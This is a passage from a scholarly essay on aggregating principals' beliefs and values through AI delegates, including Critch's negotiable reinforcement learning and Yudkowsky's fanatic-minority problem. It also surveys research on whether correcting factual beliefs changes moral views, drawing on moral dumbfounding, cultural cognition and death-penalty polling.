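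EU_1(a) > EU_1(b) and EU_2(a) > EU_2(b) together imply EU_0(a) > EU_0(b)

for all actions, then she must copy one person completely, with p_0 = p_i and u_0 = u_i for the same i. If she must also prefer an option that one person favours and the other is indifferent about, no solution exists, because copying one person means ignoring the other when the first doesn't care.

A mediator can respect the agreement to duel without taking both her beliefs and her values from one man. If she adopts the first man's beliefs and gives his values 80 percent of the weight, his victory scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4 and his defeat scores 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1.4. He believes he has a 90 percent chance of winning, so the duel scores 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = +0.22, and she allows it.

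But she will then block other agreements. Suppose a bookmaker offers the first man a present worth 0.1 if the second man bets on himself as the better shot, with 1 to gain and 2 to lose. Both men want this deal, since the second expects +0.7 from the bet. The mediator gives him only a 10% chance of winning, so she scores the deal at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2)) = −0.26. She can be sure of respecting every such agreement only if she gives the second man's values no weight.

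Mongin also considers a solution in which the mediator adds up the men's expected utilities, each calculated from his own beliefs. This respects every unanimous preference. But her choices depend only on sums of credences multiplied by stakes, so they don't show what she believes, as with Marta and her crates. The mediator has no definite view of who is the better shot, so a facts-only update of the group's beliefs would have nothing to correct.

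### Giving up some agreements on purpose

If a facts-only update gives the delegates common credences, they will sometimes reject a deal that every principal wants. But their updated preferences are easy to combine, because with shared beliefs a mediator can maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions.

Mongin argues that a mediator doesn't have to respect a spurious agreement. In his view, people's preference for something isn't alone a reason to do it, so the mediator must consider their reasons. The duellists' reasons contradict each other, so she could endorse the duel only by taking one man's side.

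Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, similarly distinguish trades based on tastes from trades based on beliefs. If one person swaps her wine for another's beer, both can be right, because tastes cannot be wrong. But if two people make a deal because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose that a unanimous preference should count only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. We can tell that the duel fails this test without knowing who is the better shot. A designer who distrusts every available expert could therefore let the delegates keep their own beliefs and cancel only the agreements that fail the test.

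Giving up spurious agreements also removes the need for a dictator. In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues apply a form of the Pareto principle only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's beliefs and values are then both weighted sums of the members':

p_0 = Σ b_i × p_i and u_0 = Σ a_i × u_i

The weights b_i add up to 1. A mediator who averages the duellists' beliefs and values, and so forbids the duel, meets this condition.

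Averaging beliefs can go badly wrong, though, as one of Mongin's examples shows. Two people know that 10 percent of the balls in an urn are white. Each draws a ball, looks at it in private and puts it back. Someone then asks them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. If both drew white, each knows the total is even only if the other also drew white, so each says 10 percent. The average is also 10 percent. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

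Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to the 2004 theorem partly because of cases like this, in which people agree on a probability only because each lacks the other's information. They argue that choosing a group's beliefs is a problem about knowledge, while combining its members' values is an ethical problem, and they see no reason to expect one theorem to solve both. This supports the facts-only rule's division of labour. The experts should pool the evidence behind the principals' beliefs rather than average the beliefs.

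None of this shows that anyone should stop the duel. Gilboa and colleagues say they argue only against using the men's agreement to justify it. Mongin likewise separates the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that citizens' unanimous decisions are legitimate. Two principals who insist on a right to make their own mistakes together could tell their delegates to carry out any deal both principals have approved, but that would be an exception to the facts-only rule.

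### Betting with influence

A designer could instead let the parties profit from their disagreement. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who jointly own a machine, know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Suppose they want a Pareto-optimal policy, so that no other policy would be better for both by their own beliefs. Critch proves that the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards whoever better predicts what it observes. After an observation o, it maximises

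w_1 × p_1(o) × EU_1 + w_2 × p_2(o) × EU_2

The starting weights are w_1 and w_2, p_i(o) is the probability party i gave in advance to the observation o, and EU_i is the utility party i now expects.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from sharing. If the chance of red is really 50 percent, the same deal is worth only 15 to each.

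The parties may also be able to divide something in any proportion. Say each party's utility is the natural logarithm of its share of a budget, so extra money matters less the more it has. Party 1 gives state A a probability of 0.8, Party 2 gives state B a probability of 0.8, and their starting weights are equal. In state A, the machine chooses Party 1's share x to maximise

0.8 × ln(x) + 0.2 × ln(1 − x)

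The best value is x = 0.8, so each party gets 80 percent of the budget in the state it considers likely and 20 percent in the other.

| Beliefs used to judge the deal | 80 percent in the favoured state, 20 percent in the other | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's own (0.8 for its favoured state) | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| Shared (0.5 for each state) | −0.92 | −0.69 |

Both parties prefer the bet when each judges it by its own beliefs. If both come to believe that the states are equally likely, neither predicts better than the other, so their weights stay equal and they split the budget equally. Under that shared belief, both are better off with the equal split than they would have been with the bet.

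The shifts in weight also compound over time. If the parties made the same predictions on three independent occasions and state A occurred each time, Party 1 would have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times Party 2's weight and 98 percent of the budget. If Party 1 wanted to fund opera and Party 2 wanted to help refugees, the refugees would lose nearly all their funding because their representative forecast badly, which has nothing to do with how much refugees matter. Common credences prevent this by keeping the weights fixed.

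Critch suggests that a person with several such outlooks might experience the shift as finding an answer to a moral question. This may fairly describe how some people change their minds, but it gives a designer no reason to think that the better forecaster has better values.

### When the facts divide people

Shared facts left the duellists and the budget parties better off, judged by the beliefs they came to share. But shared facts can also turn an agreement into a conflict. Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, where everyone wants a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group hopes that foreign goods and people will sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient, because it thinks the country is too small to attract much foreign business.

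Suppose the modernisers' delegate scores the bridge at +4 if the old way of life disappears and 0 if it survives. The traditionalists' delegate scores it at −4 and +1 in the same two cases.

| Shared or private beliefs | Modernisers' score | Traditionalists' score |
|---|---|---|
| Private: modernisers think the old way of life is 90 percent likely to disappear, traditionalists 10 percent | +3.6 | +0.5 |
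| Shared: 50 percent | +2 | −1.5 |
| Shared: 10 percent | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Before the update, both delegates vote for the bridge and have nothing to negotiate. If the experts then put the chance at 50 percent, the traditionalists' delegate turns against it. The two groups' values already conflicted, but their delegates disagree about the bridge only after both learn the same fact. This is good for the traditionalists, who would otherwise have voted for a bridge that might destroy what they love.

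The 2013 test would not have protected the two groups. Their original agreement passes it because both would want the bridge if they shared a belief of 10 percent, even though the evidence doesn't support that belief. Using common credences is stricter, because an agreement then counts only if people would want it given the best estimate, rather than any possible one.

The delegates can still compromise. If they have equal numbers of seats and bargain as though a lottery will settle the vote, the modernisers expect a score of ½ × 2 = +1 and the traditionalists ½ × (−1.5) = −0.75. Suppose strict customs controls would cut to 30 percent the chance that the old way of life disappears. A bridge with these controls scores +1.2 for the modernisers and −0.5 for the traditionalists, so both prefer it to the lottery. The traditionalists would still rather have no bridge, but they now know what they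 are conceding.

Mongin also describes a version in which everybody knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" only the second, but each group supports the bridge because it thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity too, since their reasons conflict. That standard seems too strict for a parliament, where delegates often accept a package for different reasons. A facts-only update would not change this agreement, because nobody is wrong about the facts.

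### Arguing about facts to win

If delegates can't change one another's values, evidence is one of their few ways to change one another's votes. This gives them a reason to be dishonest about it. The modernisers' delegate wants everyone to believe the bridge will change little, because the traditionalists' delegate would then vote for it. It may therefore dispute the 50 percent estimate, even though that estimate is good news by its own values.

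A delegate may also keep quiet about what it knows. Suppose Party 1 is right that state A has a probability of 0.8, and has data that would convince Party 2. If it shares the data, the parties split the budget equally, which is worth −0.69 to Party 1. If it says nothing, it can expect −0.50 from the bet. Critch suggests that parties might trade information for influence. Party 1 would want a fixed share of about 61 percent in exchange for its data. By the true probabilities, Party 2 would do better under this trade, getting −0.94 instead of an expected −1.33 from the bet. But until Party 2 has seen the data, it thinks the bet is in its favour and has little reason to accept the trade.

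Critch also warns that parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. In the budget example, Party 1 can gain by pretending to be less confident. If it claims state A has a probability of only 0.6 while Party 2 answers honestly, the machine gives it 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 percent of the budget in state A and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33 percent in state B. This split is worth −0.45 to Party 1 by its real beliefs, compared with −0.50 for telling the truth. Common credences remove this incentive to lie, because the shares no longer depend on what anyone claims to believe.

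Shared facts create a stronger temptation to present values as facts. Daniel's delegate can't make Ruth's delegate care about whether the state kills prisoners. But if it persuaded the experts to report that executions "harm society", Ruth's delegate might take this to mean that they lead to more deaths, and vote with Daniel's delegate because of what was really Daniel's moral view. A principal can also present a belief as a value to protect it from correction. Someone who opposes a vaccine because he thinks it is dangerous could tell his designer that he opposes vaccination for its own sake. No safety study would then change his delegate's vote, and other delegates might have to offer it more in return for its support.

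The designer can reduce these temptations by keeping the delegates away from the experts once the study has begun, and by asking each principal beforehand how each possible result would affect their vote. The man who opposes the vaccine would have to say that he would refuse it even if it were perfectly safe. He might be embarrassed to say this in front of the other principals, though he could still lie. It is harder to stop delegates from influencing which questions the experts study, because a delegate can honestly point out that one question matters while staying silent about others.

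### A minority that wants to do harm

Some conflicts remain even if all the delegates are honest and agree on every fact. Cederborg's fanatics, who want everyone else to suffer, are the clearest case. In his 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky shows how much power they could have.

Suppose 1 percent of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. The delegates act as though a lottery will decide, which Yudkowsky calls a random-dictator baseline. If the other 99 percent all want Heaven, each of them expects

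0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing. The majority should therefore agree to let the minority use all the world's resources as it likes, as long as the result is no worse for the majority than nothing. Yudkowsky writes that the minority "can steal the entire future".

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that the more harm people want to do, the more power they get. If the minority's Hell were only 10 times as bad as Heaven is good, the majority would expect 0.99 − 0.10 = +0.89 and would concede little. If it were 1,000 times as bad, they would expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and would accept a quite terrible outcome to avoid the lottery. Better information might make this worse, because delegates who understood what a superintelligence could do might realise that Hell could be far worse than they had imagined.

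A facts-only update would help only if the minority hated other people because of a false belief, such as that those people were poisoning the wells. The same post notes that the problem hardly matters in Bostrom's original parliament, since one person is unlikely to find plausible a moral theory that calls for hurting her other theories. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others.

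Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from a random-dictator baseline. But without that lottery, a united 51 percent could do whatever it liked to everyone else, which is the problem the lottery was meant to solve. Another proposal would keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. According to the post, this would leave the delegates with no options, because in a group of billions, every choice a powerful AI could make, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off.

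In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests limiting which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve would then have no influence, so his delegate would not have to make concessions to prevent it.

Unlike the facts-only rule, this rule restricts values, and it would need careful wording. A murderer would not approve of other people's wish to lock him up, so the AI might have to ignore that wish unless it counted as a preference about his possible victims. A fanatic might also claim to want to torture heretics for their own good, because it will save their souls. To decide whether this counts as concern for their well-being, the designer would have to settle whether heretics have souls and whether torture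 could save them.

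## Whether factual beliefs produce moral judgments

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how many real people are like Ruth, whose view of the death penalty depends on a factual belief, and how many are like Daniel, whose view does not.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Facts and Values* (1963), the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, where an attitude is any disposition to be for or against something. Two doctors who disagree about what caused an illness disagree in belief, so they cannot both be right. Two friends who want to eat together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they agree about the food, because they cannot both get what they want.

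He thinks moral arguments usually involve both. Suppose a union representative says that a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company's representative denies it. They may disagree about the cost of living or the company's profits, but they are trying to settle their disagreement in attitude. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind about wages today. The argument ends if the company comes to favour higher pay, even if the two sides still disagree about the cost of living, but it would go on if they agreed on every figure and the company still refused.

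A facts-only update removes disagreement in belief, but it removes disagreement in attitude only where attitudes depend on beliefs. Stevenson thought they often do, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes another of his examples, in which John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

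Stevenson thought that temperament, early training or social status might cause people's attitudes to differ even if they knew the complete scientific truth and reasoned perfectly. He did not claim to know how often this happens. He saw no evidence that shared beliefs will always produce shared attitudes, but he considered the assumption useful because people who make it keep looking for factual differences.

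Stevenson also held that moral judgments essentially involve attitudes, which moral realists deny. But both sides can use his distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* points out that both can accept that moral disagreements usually involve conflicting desires and often arise from conflicting factual beliefs.

### How much shared facts might settle

Some realists are much more hopeful than Stevenson. Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), argues that agreement on non-moral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about the moral issues that arise in ordinary life. He excludes from this claim many of the contrived cases that philosophers discuss and accepts that a few real questions may have no definite answer.

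Boyd's explanation is that the main human goods tend to support one another, so people who weigh them differently will usually still favour the same action. The delegates who disagreed about the drug-use site had to trade lives against disorder. Suppose the city instead considers a treatment programme that would save 6 lives and reduce disorder by 3 units. A delegate that gives disorder a weight of w scores the programme at 6 + 3w, which is positive for any weight a delegate might have. If most moral choices are like this one, Boyd may well be right. But people seldom argue for long about a programme that everyone's values favour, so the choices that reach a parliament of delegates may be the ones where goods conflict.

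Boyd also counts theological questions as non-moral. This makes his claim more plausible but less useful to a designer, because no panel of experts can tell the delegates whether God exists or what he commands. If Bob's opposition to abortion depends on such a question, Boyd can call the disagreement non-moral, but the delegates will still have to bargain over it.

Other realists make weaker claims. David Brink wrote in 1989 that many genuine moral disagreements depend on disagreements about non-moral facts. In 2003 Russ Shafer-Landau expected that agreeing on those facts, and correcting mistakes about which means serve which ends, would remove much moral disagreement. Both claims could be true even if much disagreement remained. Sampson writes in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that realists usually blame several other things too, including self-interest, bias, and failures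 of imagination and sympathy. A facts-only delegate can examine the evidence without its principal's bias, but it will still lack sympathy for strangers if its principal does.

Some disagreements may disappear once people specify what they are judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others reject. If conditions in those societies differ, both groups might be applying the same basic principle. Their delegates would then vote the same way on whether any particular society should allow polygamy.

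In a 2014 passage that Smyth quotes, Ralph Wedgwood applies the optimistic view to Aristotle's defence of slavery. According to Wedgwood, Aristotle thought non-Greeks were so mentally inferior to Greeks that slavery was in their own interests. Researchers have decisively refuted this belief. On this reading, Aristotle's moral principle was only that capable people should direct the lives of those who cannot look after themselves, which most of us accept for small children.

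Smyth objects that Wedgwood gives no evidence that the factual belief explains the moral one. Aristotle may have started by accepting slavery, like most people around him, and then looked for a justification. Smyth adds that support for slavery was nearly universal before 1700. If factual mistakes explain this, people in very different societies must all have made them, including those who enslaved prisoners of war from neighbouring peoples much like themselves.

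It is also unclear which factual belief Aristotle needed. In *Aristotle on natural slavery*, Heath (2008) argues that Aristotle knew too much about non-Greek societies to think natural slaves were unable to reason at all. Aristotle's argument requires only that they could not reason independently about practical matters. That claim is harder to refute with an intelligence test, because someone has to judge whether people are making sensible decisions about their lives. A man who thinks the only good life is a Greek citizen's might take any other way of living as evidence of bad decisions.

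### Reasons that come after the judgment

Smyth argues that words such as "human" can conceal moral judgments. His more general objection is that the factual reasons people give for their moral views often did not produce those views. In his example, someone says cockroaches are awful and we ought to exterminate them. When asked why, she says they spread disease. This could be a good reason, but she probably just finds cockroaches disgusting and would still want to exterminate them if she learned they were harmless.

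Smyth relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions and that people think of reasons afterwards. Smyth suspects that most people use deterrence this way in arguments about the death penalty, which would make Ruth unusual.

As an illustration, Smyth supposes that 75 percent of moral beliefs come from intuition and 25 percent mainly from factual beliefs. The chance that both beliefs in any pair are intuitive is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent, and the chance that both are factual is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. He concludes that factual ignorance can definitively explain only 6 percent of moral disagreements.

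The remaining 38 percent are mixed pairs, in which one person's belief is intuitive and the other's is factual. Smyth accepts in a footnote that factual ignorance can explain some of these disagreements. Ruth and Daniel are a mixed pair if we count Daniel's view as intuitive. Shared facts would end their disagreement only if executions turned out not to deter murderers. If shared facts happened to end the disagreement in half of the mixed pairs and all of the factual ones, they would settle 25 percent of disagreements instead of 6 percent.

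The calculation also assumes that the sources of the two people's beliefs are independent. This is unlikely, since people use factual reasoning more on some topics than on others. Two people who disagree about a speed limit may both be thinking about accidents, while two who disagree about burning a flag may both be relying on intuition. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption and on the 75 percent figure.

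| Assumption | Both intuitive | Mixed | Both factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent intuitive, sources independent | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 75 percent intuitive, both sides always alike | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 50 percent intuitive, sources independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90 percent intuitive, sources independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Smyth's 75 percent is a conservative estimate, not a measurement. He based it on the claim by Haidt and a co-author that their model describes the great majority of moral judgments. Smyth thinks intuition matters even more for people's deepest convictions, such as those about human equality.

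Even with an accurate percentage, a designer would not know how many disagreements facts could settle, because intuitive judgments can depend on factual beliefs. Someone who is instantly outraged to see a man kick a dog may stop being outraged when she notices that it is a toy. Her judgment was intuitive, but it depended on her belief that the dog was real. Also, two people who both reason from facts may still disagree once they accept the same facts, as Delegates A and C did about the drug-use site.

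### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's view comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The researchers asked people about Julie and Mark, fictional adult siblings who sleep together once on holiday. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged anyone who objected. If a participant mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception.

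At first 20 percent of participants thought what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and by the end of the interview 32 percent did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues call this moral dumbfounding. The idea became very influential, although *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, points out that the direct evidence for it was limited to this one study.

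If these participants' judgments didn't depend on any belief about harm, their delegates should go on condemning Julie and Mark whatever they learn about the consequences. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most participants never believed the story was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable various parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that what they did would be harmless.

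Someone who expects the siblings' relationship to suffer has a factual reason to object, and an interviewer doesn't refute it by repeating that no harm occurred in the story. Royzman and colleagues suggest that participants may have dropped the point to avoid seeming slow or uncooperative. They also cite a 1980 experiment in which people read invented cases linking risk-taking to success or failure as a firefighter. The experimenters then told them the evidence was worthless, but most of its effect on their beliefs remained.

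In a second study, Royzman and colleagues got participants to show all the signs of dumbfounding, including saying that they had no reasons when they did. The participants later took this back. In a third study, the researchers looked for people who condemned the siblings without a supporting reason. Only 14 participants had no such reason, and 3 of them disapproved. Since disapproving is not enough to count as dumbfounded, Royzman and colleagues put the true rate at about zero. They could easily have missed a small effect with so few people, but the original estimate of 68 percent looks far too high.

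These results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes facts will settle moral disagreements. Some participants in earlier studies by the same group objected that incest is inherently wrong or that people aren't supposed to have sex with relatives. They had reasons, so they were not dumbfounded, but learning that Julie and Mark were happy could not lead a delegate to revise those reasons.

Uhlmann and Zhu found that people had more trouble justifying their judgments of a harmless but offensive act than of a harmful one. They had less trouble justifying their judgment of the person's character. Some people who condemn Julie and Mark may therefore mean that the two are reckless, which could be true even if nothing went wrong.

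An earlier study by Royzman's group found that people who thought the siblings had done harm were more likely to condemn them, but people who were easily disgusted in general were not. This could be because beliefs about harm produce moral judgments, or because people who condemn an act then come to believe it is harmful.

### Moral views that shape factual beliefs

The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested this opposite view in *What Dilemma?* (2013). They asked people how wrong various acts were regardless of their consequences, and what consequences they expected. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more drawbacks they expected it to have. The pattern appeared in invented dilemmas and in real controversies, such as forceful interrogation and stem-cell research.

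The causation behind a correlation could run in either direction, so Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment. People read an essay arguing that capital punishment is either right or wrong in itself, with no information about its costs or benefits. The essays changed what readers believed about those costs and benefits, so a moral argument can change factual beliefs. The experiment doesn't show that factual beliefs never change moral ones.

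Suppose a designer finds that most principals who oppose harsh interrogation also think it produces no useful information. She might record this belief as the factual crux of their opposition. If experts then found that harsh interrogation sometimes works, her delegates would start voting for it. But if the principals had adopted the belief because they already thought harsh interrogation was wrong, the delegates would be misrepresenting them.

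Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that people form factual beliefs that fit the values of groups they belong to, which he calls cultural cognition. In a 2011 experiment, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described fictional scientists with excellent credentials to 1,500 American adults. Participants with egalitarian and communitarian values tended to call a scientist an expert if he thought climate change was a serious risk, while those with hierarchical and individualist values tended to call him an expert if he didn't think so.

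A later experiment by Kahan and three colleagues gave 1,111 people figures that were easy to misread. In one version, the figures came from a trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not. More users than non-users recovered, but the recovery rate was 75 percent with the cream and 84 percent without it, so the cream seemed to do harm. In another version, the same figures described crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the skin cream figures correctly. On gun control, their skill helped them much more when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided.

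Later work casts doubt on that last finding. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The experiment with fictional scientists also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who already thinks the climate is safe has some reason to doubt a scientist who disagrees, just as Delegate B's principal doubted the study of the drug-use site. Such a person may be using his prior honestly, however he acquired it.

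A designer who uses common credences gives the delegates the experts' figures whichever explanation is correct. The explanation matters more for how the delegates vote, because correcting a principal's belief about guns should change his delegate's vote only if that belief produced his position on gun control.

### Why economists disagree about policy

Another approach is to study people who know a lot about the relevant facts and see whether they still disagree. In *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American research universities. The economists gave their opinions of policy proposals and their best estimates of economic quantities, with a 95 percent confidence interval for each. They also answered questions about their values, such as how they would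 balance efficiency against equity.

The economists surveyed disagreed considerably about policy. Their positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or their political party. This suggests that giving them all the same estimates would not have ended much of their disagreement.

But the economists disagreed about the facts. Their estimates varied widely, by more than their confidence intervals seemed to allow. A rough estimate is also a poor measure of what someone believes. A number that an economist guesses to complete a questionnaire may have little connection with her view of a policy, even if her real beliefs about the economy strongly influence that view. The survey may also have made values look more influential than they are, because asking whether the government should redistribute more income is close to asking about particular taxes. The survey is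 still good evidence that expertise doesn't make people agree about policy, but it can't show how much disagreement would remain if the experts agreed on the numbers.

### Who seems vulnerable to harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray, Jake Womick and colleagues are closer to the optimists. They argue that liberals and conservatives both base their moral judgments on harm, but make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to it. In eight studies, they asked people how vulnerable various groups and things were, including the environment, marginalised people, the powerful and the divine. The answers helped explain disagreements about issues such as abortion, immigration and policing. Liberals tended to divide the world into the very vulnerable and the hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more similar in their vulnerability.

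If these assumptions are factual beliefs, a facts-only update could settle a lot of political disagreement. Some are partly factual. A person who thinks police officers are rarely in danger can look up how often they are injured. But whether blasphemy can harm God is a theological question. And two people who know exactly how an employer treats immigrants may disagree about whether it is mistreatment, so a rating of how vulnerable immigrants are to mistreatment may already contain a moral judgment.

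A designer could handle "vulnerable" as she would handle "harm", by asking the experts about outcomes such as injuries, assaults and lost wages. Suppose two principals accept that 2 percent of police officers and 4 percent of undocumented immigrants are assaulted each year. If one still calls the officers more vulnerable, he may be thinking of some other danger. He may also just care more about officers, in which case the experts have no factual error to correct.

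Sympathy for a group could also lead people to see it as more vulnerable. A woman whose brother joins the police will probably start noticing the dangers of his job. She may learn real facts this way, but she might have learned equally alarming facts about immigrants if her brother had married one. A delegate given both sets of facts would vote according to how much she cares about each group, and the result might surprise her.

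### Birds on strings

Richard Brandt, who later proposed cognitive psychotherapy, looked for moral disagreements that factual differences could not explain. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he studied the moral views of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults he spoke to saw little wrong with this, though many white Americans would have.

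Brandt found that the Hopi did not hold factual beliefs that would explain the difference, such as that birds can't feel pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes towards the suffering of animals. If he was right, Hopi delegates would be like the members of Kira's parliament who know that clams suffer and still don't care.

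Brandt could rule out only the factual differences he thought of, and it is hard to be sure that two groups understand an act in the same way. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who has criticised his study, also stresses that cultures are not unified groups with clear boundaries, so some Hopi may well have objected to the game. This matters less for a parliament of delegates, which represents individuals rather than cultures. One Hopi man and one American woman who agreed about everything the bird felt but still disagreed about the game would be enough to show that residual disagreement exists.

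The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer candidate. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that allows harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, where a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. John Doris and his co-authors argue that ignorance of the facts does not plausibly explain the views of white southerners today.

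Southerners may have first valued revenge as a way to protect their cattle and later come to value it for its own sake. If so, a southerner's delegate would still defend revenge no matter what it learned about theft.

Some realists reply that more systematic reflection might remove the disagreement. They are defending the claim that moral truths exist, so they need only show that the disagreement would disappear under ideal conditions. But the facts-only rule doesn't let a delegate reflect in that way. If the southerner would give up revenge only after reconsidering his values, his delegate will keep voting for it.

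## What people conclude when their facts are corrected

Researchers can test whether a moral judgment depends on a factual belief by changing the belief and seeing whether the judgment changes. They can more easily ask people what they would think if the belief were false. Researchers have tried both methods on the death penalty, the subject that divides Ruth and Daniel.

### If executions deterred nobody

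Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in Northern California. Of these, 58.8 percent favoured the death penalty, 30.8 percent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Most knew little about the facts, and they said they would keep their position even if they were wrong about deterrence. When asked for their reasons, they tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that these attitudes do not come from reasoned beliefs, and may just be an emotional reflection of people's ideological self-image.

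On this evidence, Ruth is unusual. But someone who endorses every reason may really hold several of them. Suppose a man supports executions because he thinks they deter murderers, cost less than life imprisonment and stop killers from escaping. He could give up any one of these beliefs and keep his position, though he might change sides if he gave up all three. If someone asked him only about deterrence, his view would look independent of the facts.

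The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023), in *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, point out that Ellsworth and Ross asked people for their reasons along with or just before asking whether being wrong about deterrence would change their minds. Someone who has just chosen retribution as her reason is unlikely to say that it would, while someone who has just chosen deterrence will feel pressure to say so.

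Newer surveys avoid hypothetical questions by comparing what people believe with what they support. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 66 percent of 3,554 US adults favoured the death penalty for murder and 32 percent opposed it, although 59 percent thought it did not deter serious crime (*Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, 2026). Further charts from the same survey (Oliphant and Cerda, *Appendix*, 2026) show that 50 percent of supporters and 17 percent of opponents thought it did deter serious crime. Multiplying these percentages by the shares who favoured and opposed the death penalty gives supporters and opponents who believed in deterrence as shares of all adults.

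| | Think it deters | Do not think so, or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the death penalty | 33% | 33% |
| Oppose the death penalty | 5% | 27% |

Based on these figures, support for executions should stay at 33 percent or more even if every American learned that executions deter nobody. Only the 33 percent in the top left, who support executions and believe they deter, would have a reason to reconsider. The 33 percent in the top right already doubt that executions deter anyone and support them anyway. Support would stay much higher than 33 percent if many people believe in deterrence only because they already support executions.

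Other facts may matter more. Oliphant and Cerda also report that 26 percent of opponents, or about 8 percent of all adults, think the death penalty is morally justified for a crime like murder. These opponents must have another reason to oppose it, such as the risk of executing an innocent person or unequal treatment of Black defendants, and evidence could bear on both.

The Death Penalty Information Center's *PUBLIC OPINION* (2025) summarises a 2003 Harris poll in which 69 percent supported capital punishment, but only 37 percent said they would still support it if they believed that "quite a substantial number" of innocent people were convicted of murder. So nearly half of the supporters said they would change their position if they believed this factual claim.

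These people may already have believed that courts sometimes make mistakes. In the 2026 survey, only 32 percent of supporters thought there were adequate safeguards against executing an innocent person. Most supporters apparently accept some risk, and for some of them, support depends on how large it is. An interviewer who asked only whether they believed the risk existed would miss this.

Small differences between polls on the death penalty don't mean much. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that Gallup found 49 percent support in October 2026, the lowest in 55 years and far below the figure from July. Some of the difference may come from how the pollsters reached people. When Pew Research Center ran telephone and online surveys at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 percentage points lower by telephone. Many of the experiments described below had effects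 smaller than that.

### Essays about deterrence and innocence

In 1972, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall suggested that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts about it. He made an exception for retributivists, who think that murderers deserve to die. If he was right, a designer could sort the death penalty's supporters by their reasons and expect facts to change the votes of only the non-retributivists' delegates. The exception would be large, since Clarke, Lambert and Whitt report in *Executing the Innocent* that retribution has replaced deterrence as the main justification people offer.

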